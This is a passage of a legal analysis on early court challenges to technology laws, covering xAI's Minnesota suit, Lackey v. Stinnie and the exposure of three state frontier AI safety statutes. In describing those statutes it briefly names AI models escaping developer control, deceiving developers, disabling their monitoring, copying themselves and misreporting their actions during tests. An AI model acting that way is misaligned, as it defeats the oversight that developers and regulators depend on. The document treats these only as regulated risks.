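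AI also makes it less clear whose speech a law suppresses. On MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), legal scholar Jeff Kosseff asked whether the right belongs to the company, the person writing the prompt or the person receiving the result. Minnesota argued that only Grok's users were speaking, and that xAI could not represent them because it bans and sues people who make the images in question. That objection is weaker for users who make lawful edits. They lose something if xAI blocks too much, but have no obvious reason to sue over one refused prompt.

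The people the law protects can suffer permanent harm too. Three women told a Minnesota House committee in February 2026 that a man they knew and trusted had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of others. One of them, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt. A later ruling in the state's favor cannot undo such harm, so permanent loss does not by itself favor either side.

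Minnesota called xAI's financial losses "readily compensable with damages." That is doubtful, because the Eleventh Amendment generally prevents a company from collecting damages from a state. The Eighth Circuit held in *Iowa Utilities Board v. FCC* (1996) that the threat of unrecoverable economic loss counts as irreparable harm.

xAI's problem was proof. It supported its claim with a single declaration, and Judge Donovan Frank found that it had not shown it would soon lose money or users. Its changes to Grok also weakened its case, Ticong reported. This puts challengers in a difficult position, since a company that complies seems to face no urgent threat, while one that refuses may have to pay the penalties.

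### How often early rulings hold up

A preliminary ruling rests on "evidence that is less complete than in a trial on the merits," according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), quoting an earlier decision. The opinion gives the example of protesters who wanted to form a peace sign naked on a beach, despite a state rule on beach attire. A judge held a hearing the day after they sued and let them go ahead. After considering the case fully, the judge found the rule no more burdensome than necessary and refused a permanent injunction.

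Judges who blocked technology laws early have been more consistent. Four of their cases reached a final ruling in the trial court, and the challengers won all four. The cases concerned the federal Child Online Protection Act, Arkansas's Act 689, Ohio's parental-consent law and California's AB 2839 on election deepfakes.

But the same trial judge usually issues both the early block and the final ruling, so agreement between them is a weak test of whether the block was right. The ruling against the Child Online Protection Act survived appeal, but the Ohio ruling did not. The results of any appeals in the other two cases are unconfirmed. Many cases with early blocks never reach a final ruling, because an appeals court lifts or narrows the block first or the case continues for years. Florida's 2021 social media law still had no final ruling five years after a judge blocked it.

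A lack of facts doesn't always help the challenger. It counted against xAI in the California training-data case. In Minnesota, Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The evidence isn't always thin, either. In the driver's license case behind *Lackey*, the judge heard several witnesses before issuing a preliminary injunction.

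The critics are therefore right that these rulings don't reliably predict later decisions, especially those of appeals courts. That is a good reason to require better evidence and reach a final decision quickly, but a weaker reason to make every company wait until the state punishes someone before challenging a law.

### What voters lose and what challengers choose

Legislators can claim a democratic mandate that judges lack. The Eighth Circuit held in 2008 that laws made through the democratic process deserve "a higher degree of deference," so a challenger must show it is likely to win, not just that it has a fair chance. Frank gave weight to the fact that Minnesota had passed its ban "democratically and nearly unanimously."

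A large majority doesn't make a law valid. Virginia's legislature unanimously passed a one-hour social media limit that a judge later blocked. Constitutional rights exist partly to restrain majorities, and voters have no legitimate interest in enforcing an unconstitutional law. But if a blocked law is valid, voters lose its protection while it is on hold. Georgia's parental-consent law was on hold for more than 15 months before an appeals court lifted the block.

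Challengers have less choice of court than critics suggest. A company challenging a state law usually has to sue the state's attorney general in a federal court in that state. It can sometimes choose among districts within the state, but it generally cannot challenge a Minnesota law in a friendlier court in Texas.

Challengers have considerable control over timing. A late suit gives the state and the judge only days to respond, but a challenger who waits can also be denied an early block, as happened in the case over Minnesota's election deepfake law. Masnick thought it "kind of silly" for xAI to wait so long, but he noted that last-minute challenges to such laws are common.

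### When delay pays for itself

A company can profit from a lawsuit even if it expects to lose in the end. A simple formula shows why:

**Value of suing = (monthly compliance cost × months of delay × chance of a block) − legal costs**

Suppose complying with a law would cost a large company $400,000 a month. Its lawyers charge $1 million and estimate a 40% chance of an early block, which would last 15 months before an appeals court upheld the law. The expected saving is $400,000 × 15 × 0.4, or $2.4 million, so suing is worth $1.4 million on average after legal fees. The company would gain $5 million if the judge blocked the law and lose the $1 million in fees if the judge refused.

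All the numbers in this example and the table are invented. Every row assumes that the courts finally uphold the law.

| Challenger | Monthly compliance cost | Months of delay if blocked | Chance of a block | Legal costs | Value of suing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $400,000 | 15 | 40% | $1 million | +$1.4 million |
| Large company with a weak case | $400,000 | 15 | 10% | $1 million | −$400,000 |
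| Large company facing a fast appeal | $400,000 | 4 | 40% | $1 million | −$360,000 |
| Small company | $20,000 | 15 | 40% | $1 million | −$880,000 |
| Association of 30 small companies | $600,000 | 15 | 40% | $1 million | +$2.6 million |

The large company breaks even when the chance of a block equals its legal costs divided by the full saving, which here is $1 million ÷ $6 million, or about 17%. Suing can therefore be worthwhile even when the judge will probably refuse to block the law. The small company could never justify suing alone, but 30 companies like it could justify suing together through a trade association.

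The monthly cost should include only what a block would save. If a company has built an age-check system before the judge rules, a block won't recover that expense. If it hasn't, and the law later takes effect, the block will only have postponed the expense. A company also has to consider whether the state could punish it for violations during the block if a higher court reverses the order.

Minnesota said that any financial harm to xAI from the image ban was minimal, since the company could adjust its tool. This suggests that delay was not xAI's main reason for suing, because under the formula such a low monthly cost would give it little reason to sue. Penalties could change that, since a filter that missed one prohibited image a month could raise the monthly cost by up to $500,000. xAI may also have wanted a precedent against similar laws elsewhere, or sincerely believed that the ban was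 unconstitutional.

The formula doesn't separate good challenges from bad ones, because a company saves money by blocking a law whether the law is valid or not. The company's calculation also leaves out the harm to people the law would have protected. A judge is supposed to consider that harm, but a trade association deciding whether to sue has no financial reason to.

### Who pays the lawyers after *Lackey*

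In *Lackey v. Stinnie*, the Supreme Court denied legal fees to Virginia drivers who had won only an early block on a state law. The drivers had sought the fees as the "prevailing party" under a federal law that companies can also use when they challenge state laws on free speech grounds. The ruling made it harder for challengers who win only an early block to recover their legal fees.

Virginia did not appeal the order that stopped it from suspending driver's licenses over unpaid court debts. About four months before the trial was due to start, the official in charge of licensing asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because the legislature was likely to repeal the law. He had urged legislators to repeal it, telling them that this would end the lawsuit and its "costly legal fees." The judge paused the case, and the legislature repealed the law nine months later. By then the order had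 protected the drivers for 16 months.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that the drivers had not prevailed. To prevail, plaintiffs need a court to resolve their claim conclusively and grant lasting relief, and a preliminary injunction does neither, even if later events make its effects permanent. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, said the drivers had obtained exactly what they sued for. Before the ruling, all 11 federal appeals courts that had considered the issue had allowed fees for at least some preliminary injunctions.

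The ruling changes what a state risks paying at each stage.

| What the state does | Does it owe the challenger's legal fees? |
|---|---|
| Fights to a final judgment and wins | No |
| Fights to a final judgment and loses | Usually |
| Settles through a court order that permanently resolves the claim | Usually |
| Agrees to a temporary freeze, then replaces the law | Probably not |
| Loses a preliminary injunction, then repeals the law | No, since *Lackey* |

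A state that loses an early ruling can now repeal its law and leave the challenger to pay its own legal fees. If the state keeps fighting and loses, it may owe the challenger's fees for the whole case. Freezing the law also costs the state little, as long as the two sides don't turn the freeze into a permanent order.

Jackson warned that governments would repeal laws to avoid paying. The majority called that concern speculative, because a case could continue if it included a claim for damages, and a government would have to show that it was not about to resume the conduct. Neither safeguard is likely to help much in technology cases. Challengers usually want an order against the attorney general rather than damages, and they normally no longer need that order once the law is repealed.

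Legal fees are still unlikely to determine whether a major law survives. California agreed to pay X almost $350,000 over its social media reporting law, a small sum for a large state. Colorado would probably have owed xAI nothing even before *Lackey*, because the state replaced its AI law without losing a ruling on an injunction. In 2001, the Supreme Court had already refused fees to challengers whose suits merely prompt a government to change course.

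*Lackey* matters more to challengers with little money. xAI can pay its own lawyers, and NetChoice can spread the cost among its members. The Harvard Law Review's *Civil Rights Attorney's Fees Awards Act of 1976* (2025) called the decision a "devastating blow" to civil rights suits, which often end after a preliminary injunction. Jackson expected some plaintiffs to keep litigating to recover their fees, but that also takes money. The decision strengthens the critics' complaint that early review favors the well funded, because it makes these suits harder for everyone else to afford.

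## How exposed are AI safety statutes to the same treatment?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the most capable AI models. California's has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. As of early December 2026, there are no known lawsuits against any of the three.

### Three laws with nearly the same text

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would take about three years to do that many. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers," which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

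The law is aimed at catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
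- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally.

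New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took longer to settle. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity," and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In July, Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the first state law to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

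| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Sept. 29, 2025 | Dec. 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | Jan. 1, 2026 | Jan. 1, 2027 | Jan. 1, 2027; framework and audit from Jan. 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
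| Must file a statement with the state to operate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three laws also put some duties on smaller frontier developers, but the main penalties apply only to large ones. A smaller company would therefore have trouble showing the credible threat of enforcement it needs to sue.

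### Why nobody seems to have sued

The companies most affected by these laws have mostly not fought them. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Other developers could still challenge these laws, but even xAI, which has sued three states over other AI laws, is not known to have done so.

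Legislators had also removed much of what companies disliked. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and that risk assessments of models used internally became confidential. An earlier Assembly analysis described yearly outside audits starting in 2030, which the final law does not contain. New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

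The remaining requirements cost a large developer little to meet, so delaying the law would save it little money. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The maximum penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

A less reassuring explanation for the states is that suits against the New York and Illinois laws may still be coming, since xAI challenged two other state AI laws only days before they took effect. Some companies may also prefer to lobby Congress, which could override all three laws at once.

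Low compliance costs and industry support are probably the main reasons no one has sued over SB 53. Neither would protect a stricter law, so the lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of whether courts would uphold one.

The first constitutional ruling could instead come from a case the state brings. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was "confident in our compliance." No resulting penalty under SB 53 is known.

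In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state accused the company of deceptive safety claims and called it a public nuisance. Whether the complaint also relies on SB 53 is unconfirmed. Nonprofit groups sued several developers that same month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Blocking a safety statute would not end suits based on older, more general laws.

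### Six duties and how risky each one is

The ratings below estimate how likely a judge would be to block each duty after a well-prepared challenge. They are subjective because no court is known to have ruled on any of these duties.

| Duty | Where it applies | Likeliest claim | State's best reply | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | California, Illinois | It overrides confidentiality agreements | It is ordinary employment law | Very low |
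| Incident reports to government | All three states | Compelled speech | Companies already report accidents | Low |
| Outside audits | Illinois, from 2028 | The company must publish an auditor's criticism and expose secrets | The company chooses the auditor and can redact the report | Low to moderate |
| Published frameworks and risk summaries | All three states | Compelled opinions on a disputed subject | The company describes its own practices in its own terms | Moderate |
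| Testing before release | Only as the company's own framework provides | The state is putting a vague condition on speech | It is a product safety test | Low now; moderate for a state-designed test |
| Power to stop a release or training run | None | Prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone can hear it | The power is narrow and the harm is severe | High for a release; moderate for a training run |

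**Whistleblower protection.** California and Illinois bar companies from retaliating against employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a serious danger or a violation, and from using contracts to silence them. These rules govern how a company treats its staff, and the only statement they require from it is a notice of employees' rights, like those many workplaces already display.

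An incident report needs only the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. Most of the listed events involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone, so the company doesn't have to judge anyone's opinions. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk." Engineers could disagree about when that has happened, so a challenger would have a plausible vagueness claim against that part of the duty.

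The Ninth Circuit rejected California's argument that confidential reports fall outside the First Amendment, so the state could not defend an AI safety statute on confidentiality alone. Its better argument would be that AI safety reports concern physical events and the company's own product.

Under the Illinois law, an outside auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules. The developer may not have a financial interest in the auditor or make payment depend on the result. It can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

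The publication requirement is the weak point, because a company would have to use its own website to publish someone else's criticism of its internal controls. Illinois can compare this with the auditor's opinion that public companies include in their annual reports. But financial auditors work from long-established standards, and a developer could argue that nobody yet knows what "generally accepted auditing standards" means for AI safety.

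Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audit with those required by online content laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act. That comparison could hurt Illinois in court, since American judges are suspicious of state supervision of content. The Illinois audit instead covers whether a developer follows its plan for preventing severe harm.

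**Published frameworks.** A challenger would rely on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that companies report on hate speech and misinformation. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe is also publicly debated, and a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated would still have to publish its approach to it. The most exposed provision may be the minor requirement that a company publish a "justification" when it materially changes its framework, because the Ninth Circuit treated a company's reasons for its policies as noncommercial speech.

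The states have good answers. The statutes let the developer set its own thresholds for danger and do not require it to classify what users say. In the Design Code case, Judge Milan Smith suggested that a duty to report risks unrelated to disfavored speech might be valid. Even under strict scrutiny, a state could argue that it cannot publish the information itself because only the developer has it, an argument Colorado could not make about its health warnings.

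The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. Penalizing an executive for playing down AI risk in a political debate would raise a serious free speech question. Misleading customers about a product is much easier to punish. The laws also exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

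**Testing before release.** None of the three laws prescribes a test. A developer must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and then follow that description, so any duty to test comes largely from its own framework. This makes the duty easier to defend, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

A law that made every developer pass a state-designed test would be more vulnerable. If the test measured whether a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the state would be judging the content of the model's answers. A developer's free-speech claim would be much weaker against a test of whether the model can copy itself to another computer or disable its monitoring.

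**Power to stop a release or training run.** No official can use these laws to halt a model because it seems dangerous. New York and Illinois come closest, since both bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the administrative costs. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois act both set a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and neither law lets officials reject it because they consider the model unsafe.

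If judges treated releasing a model as speech, a real power to block a release would face the strongest objection in free speech law. The nearest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the judge was right. The case shows that a risk of mass death can persuade a court to block publication, but it concerned national security and a single article. A state would have more trouble justifying a general power over future models.

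Stopping a training run is easier to defend against a free speech challenge because none of the model's output has reached the public yet. But the developer could lose a very expensive project, so a court would probably require clear criteria and a prompt hearing.

### Is building a model a form of speech?

xAI argued in its Colorado lawsuit that developing a model is expression, because developers choose how it will answer. If courts agreed, a company could invoke the First Amendment against almost any rule on how it trains or releases a model, including rules that require no disclosure.

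Several precedents support this argument. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expressive. A developer that trains its model to be blunt, cautious or funny also makes choices about what people will read.

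States can defend these statutes by arguing that they regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against posting the program because the law was aimed at its function. A frontier model is also both expressive and functional, since it can write a poem and break into a computer network.

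Two opinions discuss whether free-speech protection extends to AI output, but neither settles the question. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that when a company leaves decisions about content to an AI system, those decisions may be too weakly linked to human expression to be protected. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

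"Building a model" covers several activities that probably deserve different treatment under the First Amendment. Deciding how a chatbot should discuss abortion looks expressive. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, resembles publishing code. Running chips for months to produce those numbers looks more like manufacturing, although a state can still violate the First Amendment by burdening the tools of expression. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few large newspapers because of an exemption.

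The ink tax case could be used against the safety statutes, because they single out a few companies by their revenue and computing power. A state would answer that the ink tax had no good explanation apart from raising money from the press, while computing power is a rough guide to how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model may be. Courts will probably treat some design choices as speech without treating all regulation of AI development as censorship.

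### Where the social media cases stop being a guide

Judges blocked many social media laws because exemptions for news, sports or career sites made them depend on subject matter. The safety statutes have no similar exemptions and apply above fixed levels of computing power and revenue, whether a company's model writes news summaries or designs proteins. They also don't make adults prove their age or keep minors from lawful speech, so a challenger could not use two of the arguments that worked best against age checks.

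The definition of catastrophic risk is not fully separate from content. One of its three kinds of risk involves expert help with weapons, which a model may provide through words. The definition excludes information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere, so a developer has to consider the content of its model's output. The other two kinds, autonomous crimes and escape from control, depend on the model's actions.

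Other differences favor challengers. *Moody* requires evidence about all of a law's applications, which would be easier to provide for a safety statute because it covers a few developers and gives them nearly identical duties. A challenger could describe almost every application in one brief.

States would also have less evidence of past harm. They defended social media laws with studies of depression and sleep, but catastrophic harm from a frontier model is still largely a prediction. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a Supreme Court lead opinion required the government to show that the harms it cites are real, not conjectural, even under intermediate scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a terrorism case, however, the Court accepted that the government can act before a danger is certain. A state would need test results and records of near misses, which the reporting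 duties may eventually supply.

### Can one state regulate a national industry?

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer from this a limit on state laws that applies even when Congress has not acted, called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state law that favors local businesses over out-of-state ones is almost always invalid. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can also strike down a law that treats both alike if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

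Opponents of state AI laws often complain more broadly that California is in effect setting rules for the whole country. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very tight confinement. Nearly all of the state's pork comes from elsewhere, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

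The producers argued that a state may not, in practice, control business beyond its borders, but they did not claim that the law favored Californian farmers. The justices unanimously rejected any such general rule. They split five to four on dismissing the case because they disagreed about the balancing test. Six of them supported keeping some form of the test, so a challenger with better evidence of a heavy burden could still win.

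The safety statutes look easier to defend than the pork law. They apply equally to local and outside developers, and many of the companies they cover are based in California. A developer can publish one framework for all three states and meet the stricter 72-hour deadline for incident reports everywhere. The burden would be heavier if one state required a disclosure that another prohibited.

Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer could hardly abandon all three, but under *Ross* a law is not invalid merely because it influences national business practice.

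The commerce claim is weak against today's disclosure duties but considerably stronger against an order to stop development in another state. If California tried to stop a company with no Californian users from training a model in Texas, it would come close to directly regulating conduct elsewhere, which *Ross* did not approve. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while SB 53 has no comparable clause.

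### What would it take for federal law to override them?

Federal law preempts, or displaces, state law when Congress says so in a statute, regulates a subject so fully that it leaves states no room, or passes a law that conflicts with a state's. No federal statute sets general safety duties for frontier models, so there is currently little federal law for the three state laws to conflict with.

President Trump's December 2025 executive order does not fill that gap, because the Constitution makes federal laws and treaties supreme over state law, and a president cannot make either alone. President George W. Bush had told state courts to follow an international court's ruling on foreign prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this instruction could not override Texas's rules, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given the president that power.

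Congress could override the state laws but had not done so by early December 2026. The main proposal, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, would ban state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

On that wording, the ban would probably suspend most provisions of all three state laws, since their central duties concern how companies develop models. The whistleblower rules might survive as employment law. The loss to the public would depend on how closely the federal duties matched the state ones. A weak federal law could do more damage than a lawsuit, because it would override the state laws even if they were fully constitutional.

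The three statutes make some allowance for federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three let a developer meet some or all of its duties by following an approved federal standard, though Illinois accepts one only if it includes comparable outside audits.

### A federal law would be a different target

A federal safety statute would avoid preemption and dormant Commerce Clause claims, which apply only to state laws. The First Amendment would still apply, so a federal duty to publish risk assessments could face the same compelled speech claim as SB 53.

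Judges would probably give more weight to the government's reasons if Congress justified a statute on national security grounds. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on TikTok's ownership two days before the deadline for a sale. Congress had sent all challenges to a single appeals court, which helped the case finish within nine months of the law's signing. According to a video report that accompanied Zimmermann's article, the federal government has also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which it lifted after the company added safeguards.

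Challengers would gain some advantages too. They would have more choice of court, because a company can usually sue a federal agency either in the company's home district or in Washington. If Congress left the details to an agency, companies could also argue that the agency's rules exceeded the statute. After *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

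If Congress replaced state AI safety laws with a federal one, a single successful challenge could also leave developers with no specific safety duties anywhere in the country until the appeal ended. *Trump v. CASA* limited injunctions that protect people who have not sued, but it left open whether a judge can still set aside an agency's rule for everyone.

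## How can drafters make a law harder to stall?

The AI safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois are hard to challenge partly because of how legislators wrote them. A stricter law would need more protection, and its drafters can learn from which clauses courts have blocked and which they have let stand.

Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, drew lessons for drafters from two California cases. She advises Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that supported the state's Design Code in court. Her roadmap is most useful in the western states in the Ninth Circuit, because other appeals courts have taken different views on several of the same questions.

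Courts have tested some techniques directly. Others are conjecture.

| Technique | Has a court tested it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Define coverage by size, audience or design | Yes; two appeals courts accepted such definitions | Companies can stay just below a threshold |
| Ask for facts, not opinions | Partly; early rulings are favorable | Regulators learn less |
| Keep reports confidential | Yes; it did not save a report about harmful content | The public cannot check them |
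| Protect trade secrets | Yes, mostly outside AI | Less disclosure |
| Define key terms | Yes; undefined terms lost | A list can miss new harms |
| Build a legislative record | Yes; a record that did not match the law hurt Nebraska | Slower lawmaking |
| Add a severability clause and fallbacks | Yes | The surviving law may work badly |
| Stagger the starting dates | Partly | Some protection arrives later |
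| Finish rules before the law starts | Not directly | Rushed rules |
| Add a cure period and modest penalties | Partly; little effect in speech cases | Weaker deterrence |
| Set a deadline for suits | Not for these laws; it probably cannot bind federal courts | False confidence |
| Let the legislature defend the law | Yes | The state may speak with two voices |
| Limit agreed freezes | No | The attorney general loses flexibility |
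| Settle penalties for a blocked period | No; the Supreme Court left the question open | Depends on the rule chosen |
| Leave enforcement to private suits | Yes; it can prevent early review | People may give up valid rights |

### Measure size and behavior, not subject matter

A single exemption for career sites exposed Nebraska's age-check law to strict scrutiny. Drafters can test each exemption by asking whether a company could escape the law just by changing its subject matter. If it could, a judge will probably consider the law content-based.

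Definitions based on numbers have fared better in court. In the Design Code appeal, NetChoice cited seven trial court rulings in which a law's definition of the companies it covered had exposed the whole law to strict scrutiny. Judge Milan Smith answered that all seven concerned social media laws that distinguished between types of speech. In an earlier Ohio ruling, the court had rejected the claim that a definition based on users' ages depended on content. Smith also distinguished the data a business receives, such as the number of children using its service, from the content it publishes.

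Thresholds based on computing power and revenue are even further removed from content than those based on the age of an audience. But a developer can train a model just below the computing threshold, and better training methods may give a smaller model the same dangerous abilities. SB 53 has a state department recommend updates to its definitions each year, but the legislature still has to adopt them. Letting an agency change the threshold would be faster, though it would give opponents another decision to challenge.

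### Collect facts and let the state interpret them

The Ninth Circuit blocked California's requirement that companies report on hate speech and misinformation because it made them take positions on contested subjects. A safety statute can instead require developers to report what tests they ran, when, and with what results. California's training-data law requires facts of this kind, and a court denied xAI's first request to block it, although xAI's appeal is undecided.

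The regulator can then publish its own assessment of the facts. States have often lost in court to the argument that the government could deliver the message itself, and under this arrangement it would. No court has ruled on such an arrangement for AI safety, but a state is generally free to express its own views. The regulator would need staff who can interpret the results, and it would lose the developer's judgment, which may be the most useful part of a risk report.

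Confidential filing did not save the Design Code's risk reports, but it can keep dangerous details away from attackers.

A statute should say at the start what the state may publish, because trade secrets are a form of property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker had no claim over data it submitted after Congress had said the government could disclose it, but could have a claim over data it had submitted under an earlier promise of secrecy. Early notice may not be enough if the secrets are valuable. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

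A small choice of wording affects this risk in Colorado's October 2026 draft rules. The rules would require businesses using automated decision tools to name their sources of personal data, including data brokers. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that this could expose trade secrets and asked for categories of sources instead. Listing only categories is safer for businesses but makes it harder for someone to trace an error to the broker that supplied it. As a compromise, the rules could require businesses to give the names to the regulator and only the categories to the public.

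### Define the harm as well as the state of mind

Drafters sometimes try to fix a vague duty by punishing only companies that knew, or had reason to know, that they were causing harm. California tried this in the Design Code, which barred uses of data that a business had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to a child. Smith held that the knowledge requirement did not help, because a business cannot know that it is causing a harm the law does not define.

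The ban on dark patterns had a similar flaw, because the law defined a dark pattern but not the harm that made one illegal. It also referred to "the child," so a business with millions of young users might be liable if even one of them lost sleep. Holland & Knight warned that other states' design code laws use the same terms and could face the same challenge.

In an AI statute, a drafter could likewise replace the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" with a list of events, such as a model disabling its monitoring or giving false information about its actions during a test. The list would miss some future dangers, so the statute could let a regulator add events, provided each addition applied only to later conduct.

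### Make the record match the law

Nebraska offered evidence about personalized feeds, but its law also covered sites without them. The state's expert report also discussed no scientific evidence on whether the law's main remedy, parental monitoring or control, helps. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska observed that legislators could have targeted addictive features.

Testimony in the record also hurt the state. Nebraska's attorney general had told a legislative committee that minors needed protection from "inappropriate material," including content about drug use and suicide. The judge cited this as a sign that the state was trying to restrict speech about certain subjects, even if the law's text was neutral.

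A law is safer if its drafters collect the evidence first and base its definitions on it. For an AI statute, that means linking each duty to a specific danger and explaining why existing law does not deal with that danger. Test results and incident reports would be more persuasive than general warnings. An early reporting law can supply this evidence for a stricter law later, but the stricter law has to wait until the evidence is collected.

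### Write duties that can survive alone

When a court finds part of a law invalid, it has to decide whether the rest can continue. State law governs that decision for a state statute, even in federal court. California courts ask whether the invalid part is separable in three ways:

- **Grammatically:** a court can remove the words without damaging the text that remains.
- **Functionally:** the remaining provisions still work.
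- **Volitionally:** the legislature would have preferred the remaining law to no law at all.

In California, a severability clause creates a presumption that the rest of a law should survive if a court strikes down part of it. The Design Code had no such clause, but Smith did not treat its absence as decisive. He pointed to the legislature's statement of purpose as possible evidence that it would have wanted to keep the remaining protections. Nebraska's severability clause made it possible to block only part of that state's law.

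A severability clause cannot separate provisions that depend on each other, such as the Design Code's risk reports and the grace period that was blocked with them. The duty to estimate users' ages escaped the block for the time being, partly because it did not refer directly to the risk report provisions, although it mentioned a business's "data management practices," a term those provisions linked to harmful content. Drafters should give each duty its own text and put shared terms in a neutral definitions section, though this will make the law longer and more repetitive.

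A fallback goes further than a severability clause because it specifies what replaces an invalid provision. Congress used one in a 1985 budget law that gave an official the power to determine automatic spending cuts. The law also included a second procedure in case a court rejected the first. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the official's role and left the second procedure in place.

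Drafters can also specify what happens if a court strikes down an exemption. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court found that a ban on automated calls to cell phones unlawfully exempted calls to collect government debts. It removed the exemption and kept the ban, so the political consultants who had sued still could not make the calls. A clause requiring the same result in a technology law would give challengers less reason to attack a small exemption, because winning might only extend the law to more companies.

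A legislature can leave only so much repair work to judges. In a law on abortion clinics, Texas asked courts to preserve every valid application of every provision, one by one, and the Supreme Court refused in *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016). A short clause naming two or three fallbacks is more likely to work.

### Start with the safest duties and finish the rules early

If every duty starts on the same day, a challenger can call the whole law an emergency. Staggered dates let the legally safest duties begin while companies and courts deal with the others. In an AI statute, whistleblower protection and incident reporting could start first, followed by published frameworks and then outside audits or required tests.

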